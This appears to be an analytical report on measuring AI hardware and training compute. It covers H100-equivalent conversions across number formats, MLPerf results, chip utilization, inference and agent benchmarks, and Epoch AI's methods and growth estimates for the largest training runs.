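A100, H100 and Blackwell chips each convert to the same number of H100-equivalents (H100e) in 16-bit as in 8-bit. Google's TPU v4 converts to half as many in 8-bit, because it runs at 275 trillion operations per second in both formats, while the H100's speed doubles from 990 trillion in 16-bit to 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. A TPU v4 therefore has 0.28 of an H100's speed in 16-bit and 0.14 in 8-bit. Epoch AI's sales table uses the 8-bit figure and counts the approximately 263,000 TPU v4s it lists between the fourth quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023 as about 36,000 H100e. In 16-bit, the format in which most developers were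 training at the time, those chips had the speed of about 73,000 H100s. The V100's H100-equivalent value is four times lower in 8-bit than in 16-bit, because its Tensor Cores did not support 8-bit numbers.

The choice of number format, and of dense or sparse speed, also changes how fast chips seem to improve. Between the A100 in 2020 and Rubin in 2026, peak speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.5 a year for dense 16-bit calculations and 1.7 a year for dense 8-bit ones. Comparing the A100's dense 16-bit speed with Rubin's sparse 4-bit speed gives a factor of 2.3 a year.

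Colossus 2 has nearly 190 times the peak speed of GPT-4's cluster when both use the same format, whether 16-bit or 8-bit, because the chips at both sites are twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. If GPT-4's A100s trained in 16-bit, as was standard, and Colossus 2 ran a model in 8-bit, the ratio would be about 375. If Colossus 2 used dense 4-bit instead, it would be more than 1,000.

With Rubin, H100e counts and 16-bit speed will diverge for Nvidia's own chips too. A company that replaced its HGX B200s with the same number of Rubin chips would have 3.9 times as many H100e but only 1.8 times the 16-bit speed.

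## Measured chip performance: benchmarks, utilization and memory

On the H100e scale, a Rubin chip counts for 3.5 times as much as a B300 in a GB300 rack. In its first MLPerf Training results, in November 2026, Rubin trained models only 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the B300. When the two chips ran AI agents, Rubin outperformed the B300 more than tenfold for the same electric power. How much of its peak speed a chip delivers depends on the task, the software and how quickly the chip can move data.

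### How MLPerf Training works

MLPerf Training is the standard public benchmark for training hardware. MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, publishes new results about twice a year. Each test specifies a model, a dataset and a quality target. Participants train the model on their own machines until it reaches the target, and their score is the time this takes.

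The quality target keeps a machine from scoring well through fast but inaccurate arithmetic. A 4-bit run may process more text per second than an 8-bit run but need more text to reach the same loss, and the time taken to reach the target reflects both effects. In June 2026, participants used several 4-bit methods, according to MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026), a press release reissued to fix two company names.

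Training settings can affect training time more than the choice of chip does. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), a collection of participants' own statements, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) reports that it took 475 minutes to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to the benchmark's target on one rack of GB300s. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which training makes only small updates, cut the time to 158 minutes. Reducing the batch size (the amount of text processed between updates) then cut it to 50 minutes. HPE entered the faster runs in the benchmark's open division, which allows such changes. Comparisons between chips normally use the closed division, which restricts them.

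### Gains from one generation to the next

Nvidia (2026) compared Rubin with the GB300 on all seven tests of the November 2026 round. With 1,024 chips each, Rubin took 4.14 minutes to train DeepSeek-V3 to the target and the GB300 took 8.03. Per chip, Rubin was 1.6 times as fast on two smaller language models, and 1.5 times as fast on an image generator and on fine-tuning Llama 2 70B. It was 1.4 times as fast per chip on a recommender system and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers.

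Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 with the same number of chips in the June 2026 round. What The Chip Happened's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, a page for investors with figures calculated from the published results, puts the GB300 at 5.4 times the speed of the H200 in fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on eight chips. The table compares these gains with the gains in dense peak speed.

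| Step | Measured gain per chip | Gain in 16-bit peak | Gain in 8-bit peak | Gain between the fastest formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 to GB300 | 5.4 (one test) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 (8-bit to 4-bit) |
| GB200 to GB300 | Up to 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 (4-bit on both) |
| GB300 to Rubin | 1.4 to 2 (seven tests) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 (4-bit on both) |

The H200, like the H100, doesn't support 4-bit floating-point numbers. A 5.4-fold gain is more than twice what the GB300's faster 8-bit arithmetic could provide at equal utilization, so much of it probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic. A gain AMD reported to MLCommons also combines a newer chip with a smaller number format. Its MI355X, using a 4-bit format and newer software, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B 3.5 times as fast as its MI300X had a year earlier with an 8-bit format.

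The GB300's lead over the GB200 is larger than any difference in their peak speeds. Nvidia attributes the lead to more memory and a higher power limit. With more memory, a chip can keep intermediate results that it would otherwise recalculate. Developers can also divide the model among fewer chips, which reduces the traffic between them.

Rubin's gain in training is close to its increase in 16-bit peak speed and well below its increase in 8-bit peak speed, so its H100e value overstates what it has so far added to training. The gap may narrow as the software improves. Nvidia has already rerun three of the tests faster with newer software, though MLCommons has not verified those runs. Nvidia also raised the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 by 27% in three months of 2026 through software alone.

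### Limits of the benchmark

Companies choose whether to take part and which chips and tests to enter. The June 2026 round had 24 participants, and What The Chip Happened counts 197 of the 227 closed-division results as runs on Nvidia chips. AMD entered three of the seven tests. Amazon and the Chinese chipmaker Huawei did not take part, so the round provides no direct comparison with Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend chips.

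In the November round, Google (2026) published 10 results on its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, and on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Earlier in the year, it had left Ironwood out of MLPerf's separate benchmark for running models, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. A result may be missing because the chip is slow on that test, or because its maker had no time or commercial reason to prepare an entry.

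Participants also tune their software heavily. For the June round, Nvidia's engineers combined many small operations on the chip and removed pauses in which it waited for instructions from a CPU. These changes made training 93% faster on GPT-OSS 20B, a small model from OpenAI, and more than 8% faster on DeepSeek-V3. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* argues that benchmark participants often submit software built specially for the test, though SemiAnalysis has an interest in making this claim because it runs a competing benchmark. Others can reproduce at least some tuned results, as AMD's hardware partners came within 6% of AMD's own times.

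MLCommons replaces tests as models change, which makes it difficult to compare results over long periods. In June 2026 it added DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B, both mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. By November it had dropped Llama 3.1 405B and added a reinforcement-learning test. Only three tests appear in all three rounds from November 2025 to November 2026: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 70B fine-tuning, and the image generator FLUX.1.

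Record times are a poor guide to progress per chip because they also depend on how many chips a company uses. The record for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 10 minutes in November 2025 to 7.07 minutes in June 2026, but the number of Blackwell chips rose from 5,120 to 8,192. The later run therefore used about 58,000 chip-minutes, 13% more than the earlier run's 51,000.

Chips with the same arithmetic circuits can perform differently. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on GH200s, which combine a Hopper GPU with an Nvidia CPU, and on H200s. With the same number of chips, the GH200s took 30% to 35% longer. KRAI measured a power draw of about 510 watts for each GH200 and 700 for each H200, and attributes most of the gap in training time to the difference in power.

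### Why utilization stays below 100%

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them from memory. How often it can reuse each number determines whether memory or arithmetic limits its speed. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* sets out the usual way of calculating this, called the roofline model:

attainable FLOP/s = the lower of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

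Each second, an H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes from memory and do 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations, so it must do about 296 operations per byte fetched to reach its peak speed. Multiplying large matrices easily meets this ratio because each number is used in many products. Other steps in a neural network, such as rescaling a list of values, do only a few operations per number and leave most of the arithmetic circuits idle.

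The shape of the matrices a model multiplies also affects a chip's measured speed. Google Cloud gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, which divides part of its work into blocks 64 numbers wide. Recent TPUs multiply blocks of 256 by 256, so they fill the unused space with zeros and spend time multiplying them. A test with this model would therefore understate the speed a TPU can reach with a model whose blocks are wide enough to fill its circuits.

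Chips in a cluster must also exchange data. In a mixture-of-experts model, the specialized parts, called experts, are spread across different chips. Every layer sends tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and then back again. Nvidia's June 2026 software ran nearly all of these transfers at the same time as the calculations, which made DeepSeek-V3 training 8% faster.

Developers often divide a large model into stages, with each group of chips handling several layers and passing its results to the next group. If one stage takes longer, the others have to wait for it. For DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia moved layers between stages and shortened the slowest step, which reduced the imbalance between stages to less than 1% and saved about 4% of the total time.

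These losses usually grow with the number of chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s at three scales in June 2026:

| Chips | Time to target | Chip-minutes | Efficiency compared with 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 minutes | 11,300 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 3.09 minutes | 12,700 | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 minutes | 16,500 | 69% |

CoreWeave's largest run used 46% more chip time than its smallest to reach the same result, which the company calls "near-linear scaling". Communication between chips explains only part of a loss like this. Larger clusters also usually process larger batches, and beyond a certain batch size a model learns less from each additional piece of text. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia kept about 97% efficiency on Rubin between 256 and 1,024 chips, but CoreWeave's smallest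 cluster was twice as large as the largest in that test.

Failures hardly affect MLPerf results, because the runs last minutes. At the speed Nvidia reports for the GB300, the eight-minute DeepSeek-V3 test uses about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, around 1/4,000 of the compute used to train the original model. Parts break during runs that last months, and Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1. Google Cloud recommends measuring "goodput", the rate of work that advances the training, after accounting for time lost to faults, network stalls and restarts from saved copies of the model.

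### Reported utilization by generation

Public utilization figures come from training runs, analysts' estimates and short tests. In the table, useful speed is the rate of arithmetic that counts towards the model, in trillions of operations per second per chip. The GB300 percentages are Nvidia's reported speeds divided by the chip's dense 8-bit peak of 5,000 trillion operations per second, assuming the model trained mostly in 8-bit.

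| Chip | Model or setting | Format | Utilization | Useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | GPT-4, SemiAnalysis estimate | 16-bit | 32–36% | 100–112 |
| TPU v4 | Google's PaLM, 2022 | 16-bit | 46% | 127 |
| H100 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 16-bit | 38–43% | 380–430 |
| H100 | Best case for trillion-parameter models, 2024 | 16-bit | 40% | 396 |
| H100 | Best case for trillion-parameter models, 2024 | 8-bit | 35% | 693 |
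| GB300 | DeepSeek-V3, early 2026 | 8-bit | 26% | 1,298 |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-V3, June 2026 | 8-bit | 33% | 1,648 |

These figures also allow a rough comparison of the A100 and the H100. Assuming 34% utilization for the A100, useful speed in 16-bit rose by a factor of 3.7, while peak speed rose by 3.2. With the H100 in 8-bit, the gain in useful speed is 6.5. From the H100 to the GB300, both in 8-bit, useful speed rose by a factor of 2.4 and peak speed by 2.5. On this evidence, peak speed in the same number format has been a fair guide to training speed from the A100 to Blackwell. But the comparison is loose because the models differ and the GPT-4 estimate includes some of the computing time lost to failures, while Nvidia's figures for the GB300 come from software tests.

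A faster number format can lower utilization while making training faster. When an H100 moves from 16-bit to 8-bit, its utilization falls from 40% to 35%, but its useful speed rises by 75%. Utilization falls because the chip's peak speed doubles, while memory traffic, communication and the steps that stay in 16-bit or 32-bit don't speed up as much.

A utilization figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number format of the peak it is based on. The GB300's measured speed of 1,648 trillion operations per second is 66% of its 16-bit peak, 33% of its 8-bit peak and 11% of its 4-bit peak. An analyst who applied the familiar 35% utilization to the 4-bit peak would expect 5,250 trillion, more than three times the measured speed.

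The method of counting operations also affects utilization. Nvidia says the GB300 processed 6,338 tokens a second, which works out at 260 billion operations per token. The usual approximation of 6 operations per active parameter gives a lower figure for DeepSeek-V3, 222 billion, because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. By that count, utilization is 28%. Google Cloud prefers to compare chips by the tokens they process per second on the same model, which avoids both problems.

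### Why peak speed misranks chips for serving models

A language model answers a request in two phases. It first processes the prompt, handling many tokens at once. The chip uses each parameter it reads from memory for all of these tokens, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. The chip reads the parameters again for each new token, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, usually limits this phase.

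Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with a peak speed low enough to stay under the 2023 export limits. Its 8-bit peak is 296 trillion operations per second, about one seventh of the H100's, but it has more memory and can read it faster. The table compares the best possible times on a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit peak, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 296 |
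| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Processing a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Reading all parameters once | 21 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Most tokens per second for a single user | 48 | 57 |

The H20 could generate text for a single user 19% faster than the H100, although it counts as only 0.15 H100e. The arithmetic for one token takes the H100 about 0.07 milliseconds, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time when it serves one user.

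Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, since reading the parameters once can produce a token for each user. Ignoring the memory each conversation needs, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295. With enough simultaneous users, or with long prompts and short answers, the H100's advantage approaches the full factor of 6.7.

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of accelerator and also found that their relative performance depended on the task. The most extreme example was Groq, a chip with about a tenth of the H100's peak speed. It keeps all its data in very fast on-chip memory, and on some individual operations it was up to 300 times as fast as an H100. That memory is small, however, so a large model needs many chips. Holding Llama 3.1 70B takes between 2 and 576 chips, depending on the accelerator.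 In the paper's calculations for that model with a very long prompt, Groq was among the best choices for generating text if communication between chips took no time, but not when the calculations included that time.

The team's power measurements also fit the two-phase account. Nvidia's GPUs drew only 45% to 60% of their rated power while generating text.

### Benchmarks for AI agents

Agents make memory still more important. A coding agent may call a model hundreds of times in one session, and each call includes the conversation so far. To avoid processing all of it again, the chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache. This cache shares the chip's limited fast memory with the model's parameters.

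*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced SemiAnalysis's benchmark for coding-agent workloads in August. SemiAnalysis recorded 393 of its own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and removed their content while keeping the pattern of repeated text. The benchmark replays these sessions at their original pace and varies how many run at once. It measures the delay before an answer begins, the speed at which each user receives text, and total output per chip and per dollar. SemiAnalysis runs it on more than 1,000 chips.

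The requests have much more input than output. In the tests with DeepSeek-V4, the median request contained 88,000 input tokens and produced 413 output tokens. A tenth of the requests had more than 272,000 input tokens.

The B200 and B300, two Blackwell systems with the same 8-bit peak, handled this load differently. The B300 has 50% more memory, but a B300 server could keep about twice as many tokens in its cache (43 million against 22 million), presumably because the parameters take up the same space on both. With 384 sessions running at once, 91% of the input was already in the B300 server's fast memory. With 196 sessions on the B200 server, the share was 73%, and nearly another 20% came from slower memory in the same server. The two systems still delivered similar output per dollar, because the B300 costs more to run.

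The gap in performance per dollar between chip generations can be much larger than the gap in peak speed. On Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters, Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 in 4-bit delivered 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100. The B300's peak speed is 2.5 times the H100's in 8-bit and at most 7.6 times when each chip uses its fastest format, before allowing for the B300's higher cost. On DeepSeek-V4, by contrast, the older H200 was competitive per dollar with the B200 when few sessions ran at once. It fell behind at higher loads because it ran short of memory.

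Software can change the chips' ranking within days. AMD's MI355X matched the B200's performance per dollar on DeepSeek-V4 in one common setup until August 21, when improvements to the widely used program vLLM put the B200 ahead. On Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the MI355X with AMD's own software beat even the GB300 over part of the range. Few large customers use that software, according to Quilici and colleagues, so those results may be a poor guide to the chip's performance in practice.

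In September SemiAnalysis published early results for Google's Ironwood. When each user received 20 tokens a second, an Ironwood chip handled 9,364 tokens a second in total, compared with 8,903 for the B200 and 8,925 for the B300. Using its own estimates of hourly cost, SemiAnalysis calculated that Ironwood processed 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300.

Koparkar reports that Rubin processed more than 10 times as many tokens per watt as the GB300 when running Kimi K3 on MLPerf Endpoints, a new MLCommons benchmark that runs agents and checks that they finish their tasks. MLCommons has yet to verify this provisional result. The underlying figures work out to about 1,290 tokens a second per chip for Rubin and 46 for the GB300, a factor of 28.

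This large factor reflects the test conditions as well as the chips. Both systems had to give each user at least 50 tokens a second. The GB300 system did so while handling 48 requests at once, and the Rubin system while handling 1,024. If 50 tokens a second was close to the GB300 system's maximum speed per user, it had little capacity left to serve many users at once, and a lower speed requirement would probably reduce Rubin's lead.

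### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The weight given to each factor greatly affects a chip's score. An H20 scores higher than an H100 if only bandwidth counts, but about a seventh as high if only arithmetic counts. The right weights depend on how long the prompts and answers are and how many users share a chip.

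Epoch AI combined the index with its data on chip sales and found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, agentic capacity would double every 5.4 months and 8-bit capacity every 8.7. Each unit of 8-bit compute supported about 77% more agentic work at the end of the year than at the start.

That result points in the same direction as the tests of individual chips, in which newer hardware's performance on agents rose more than its peak speed. Rubin's training performance has so far risen less than its 8-bit peak speed, so the 4.6-fold growth can't serve as a measure of growth in training capacity.

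## Estimates of the compute used in single training runs

The two standard ways to estimate how much arithmetic went into training a model are to count the operations that the training requires and to work out how many operations the hardware could have done in the time it ran. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) credits both methods to *AI and Compute*, a 2018 post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI.

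### Counting operations

A language model handles each token by multiplying its parameters by input values and adding up the products, which takes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass, and it produces a prediction. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how to correct the parameters. For each layer, the chip calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can correct the earlier layers too. Each of these calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. The backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter, which makes six in all:

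training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Estimates of training compute for a mixture-of-experts model include only the parameters active for each token. For any model, the token total includes repeats, so if a developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens are counted twice.

The shortcut is approximate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, calculates the training compute of the original 2017 Transformer layer by layer. That model needed about 3.1 × 10^8 operations for a forward pass on one token, and its developers trained it on 25,000 tokens at a time for 300,000 steps. Including the backward passes, the total is 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut multiplies all 213 million parameters by six and by the number of tokens, which gives 9.6 × 10^18, or 37% too high. The excess comes from about 60 million parameters in the tables that turn words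 into numbers, because the model looks values up in these tables instead of multiplying by them. Without those parameters, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18.

Such tables are a tiny share of the parameters in today's much larger models, and the shortcut tends to underestimate compute instead. For DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia's fuller count was 17% higher than the shortcut's.

### Working from chips and time

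The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilization. OpenAI disclosed, for example, that it trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image generator Image GPT, for about 2,500 V100-days. It gave neither the number format nor the utilization. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilization of 30%:

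2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

If OpenAI had used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, the estimate would be one-eighth as large. The number format affects the estimate only by determining which peak speed to use. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit training does not change its total.

Utilization is usually the hardest input to find. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, but it also cites published figures outside that range, such as about 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. It therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information to use either method.

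### Three models worked both ways

The table gives estimates from both methods for GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and MAI-Base-1, which Microsoft trained on Blackwell chips. The last row is the number of operations counted divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time at their dense 16-bit peak.

| | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | MAI-Base-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 280 billion | 405 billion | 34.7 billion |
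| Training tokens | 13 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 30 trillion (main phase) |
| Operations counted | 2.2 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| Chips | 25,000 A100s | Up to 16,384 H100s | 8,192 GB200s |
| Chip-hours | 54 to 60 million | 30.8 million | 4.2 million |
| Most the chips could have done | 6.1 to 6.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Implied utilization | 32% to 36% | 34% | 17% |

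The hardware figures in *GPT-4 Tokens* and the count of operations both give about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. But all of the inputs come from one unofficial report, by Patel and Wong, and they may not be independent. Dividing the counted operations by what 25,000 A100s could do in 100 and in 90 days gives utilizations of 32.4% and 36.0%, the same range as in the report. Someone probably calculated the utilization from the parameters and tokens. If so, the hardware method would give the same total even if the inputs were wrong.

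The estimate for GPT-4 also depends on which parameters and tokens are counted. The model reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters, of which 280 billion are active. Using the total instead of the active count would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than six times too high. The 13 trillion tokens include repeats, since OpenAI reportedly trained on its text twice and its code four times. Counting each token in the dataset only once would make the estimate too low.

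Llama 3.1 405B is a better test because Meta published the inputs for both methods. It reported the parameters and tokens, as well as the chip-hours and a utilization of 38% to 43% while training was running. The estimate based on chip-hours and utilization is 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% to 25% more than the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP calculated from parameters and tokens.

Interruptions explain part of the difference. Training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and Meta's engineers planned another 47 for work such as software updates. Meta still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training. If the chips ran at 41% utilization for 90% of the time, the average over all chip-hours would be 37%, not far above the 34% in the table. The rest of the gap may come from chip-hours spent on later stages of training.

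Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the parameters, tokens and number of chips for MAI-Base-1, the base of Microsoft's first large reasoning model. Microsoft lost 51 hours of the main phase, or 10% of the total, to faults and slowdowns, so the phase lasted about 510 hours. The implied utilization was about 17%, half that of the other two models. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the time, and assumed the usual 30% to 50% utilization, would have estimated 1.1 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about two to three times too high and would have put the main phase above the EU's legal threshold of 10^25. One likely reason for the low utilization is that the model is very sparse. It uses less than 4% of its 962 billion parameters for any one token, so its chips spend a lot of time exchanging data for each operation they do.

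Estimating the number of training tokens from a model's size is also unreliable. Microsoft AI ran most of its architecture tests with 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, close to the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. For its main runs it typically uses 500 to 1,000, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to serve. MAI-Base-1 used about 865 in its main phase, nearly six times as many as an estimate based on 150 would give.

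### Models whose developers publish neither

The leading laboratories have mostly stopped publishing the inputs for either method. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It gave no number for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

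When the inputs are missing, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score, and takes the median over all the benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated their compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about a third too low. For DeepSeek-V2 it gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the true figure of 1.0 × 10^24.

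This method estimates a model's training compute from its performance, assuming that models that perform similarly took similar amounts of compute to train. Training methods improve every year, so a recent model can appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI therefore compared models whose compute is unknown only with efficient ones. It did not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which score higher partly because they use more compute when they answer.

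Training compute can also be estimated from cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI derived from this a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, about a ninefold difference.

Epoch AI's database gives each model a confidence label. "Confident" means that the true value has a 90% probability of being within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, the label puts GPT-4's training compute between 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice as much as GPT-3's, and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4's. The label is a broad category, not an error bar calculated for GPT-4. Charts that plot each estimate as a single point don't show this uncertainty.

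### How fast training compute has grown

Published growth rates differ mainly because analysts chose different models and periods. In the table, the 2018 result is from Amodei and Hernandez, and the 2022 results are from Sevilla and colleagues. The later results are from Epoch AI, whose *Trends in AI* is the source for 2026.

| Year of analysis | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year (range) |
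|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 |
| 2022 | 19 early systems | 1952–2010 | 21 months | 1.5 (1.3–1.6) |
| 2022 | 72 "regular-scale" models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 (2.5–6.9) |
| 2022 | 16 "large-scale" models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 (1.6–2.9) |
| 2024 | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) |
| 2024 | Ten largest at any time | 2010–May 2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) |
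| 2024 | Ten largest at any time | 2018–May 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) |
| 2024 | Ten largest language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.2 months | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) |
| 2026 | Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 (4–6) |

Training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months, the widely known rate that OpenAI had reported. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, had used an exceptional amount of compute. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years.

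Sevilla and colleagues explained both results by splitting the models into two groups. For most models, training compute had doubled every five to six months since about 2010. From late 2015, they argued, large companies trained a separate group of models, whose compute started about a hundred times higher and grew more slowly. An analyst who treated both groups as one trend would see very fast growth up to 2017 and very little afterward.

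Their 2.3-fold rate for the large-scale models is the lowest in the table for the years since 2010, and one of the least well supported. It is based on only 16 models, which the team chose by intuition before finding a statistical rule that fit the choice. They warned that the slower growth might be noise.

By 2024 Epoch AI had replaced this grouping with a less subjective rule, calling a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest when it came out. With three times as many estimates as in 2022, it found that compute had grown 5.3 times a year since 2010, with good evidence that growth slowed around 2018. It tentatively favored the explanation that researchers had at first used far less hardware than was available and could scale up quickly, but beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

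The estimated growth rate since 2018 depends on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to learn from. Including them lowers the rate from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, because the starting point is much higher.

The training compute of language models grew faster at first, at 9.5 times a year between 2017 and 2024. These models started small and caught up with the largest models of other kinds around 2020. Since then, their training compute has grown close to 5 times a year, and Epoch AI recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary of growth for notable and frontier models together.

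Epoch AI checked its growth rate by projecting forward from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two. This tests consistency more than prediction, because GPT-4 was among the models Epoch AI had used to find the growth rate.

The figure for 2026 is again 5 times a year, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6. Random errors in single estimates largely cancel out in a trend like this, but errors caused by a change in the quality of the evidence may not. Most estimates for 2020 come from published inputs, and many recent ones don't. If the recent estimates were all too high by a factor of 3, true growth over five years would be 4.0 times a year instead of 5. If they were all too low by the same factor, it would be 6.2.

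Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes the largest share of growth in training compute to more chips per run, followed by longer training and better hardware. On a logarithmic scale, it attributes about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models to the number of chips, and 48% among the five largest.

### The largest known runs

The table shows some of the largest models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list and what each estimate rests on.

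| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Secondhand reports of chips and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmarks and some hardware details |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and tokens |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware and xAI's statements |
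| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmarks |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |

Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, and it used about nine times as much compute as the previous record-holder in the table, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. In its mid-2026 summary, Epoch AI listed xAI's next model, Grok 4, as the largest training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The difference between the Grok-3 and Grok 4 estimates is well within the margin of error.

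The record for training compute grew about 24-fold in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or 3.9 times a year. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Growth of 5 times a year would have raised the record to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, but Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest run. Either the largest runs grew more slowly that year, or a developer carried out a larger one without releasing enough information for an estimate. Grok 4's total is therefore best read as a minimum for the true record.

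Hardware for a much larger run already existed. *Today's largest data center...* (Lee, 2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training about 70 times in the 90 to 100 days the original took. That comes to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4.

The entry for GPT-4.5 is doubtful. Epoch AI's later article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4.5's initial training, for illustration, at around $200 million and the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If compute was proportional to cost, GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the figure in the table. A footnote places GPT-4.5 only slightly below Grok 4 in cost, which would put the estimate even further above the table's figure.

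### GPT-5 and the question of a slowdown

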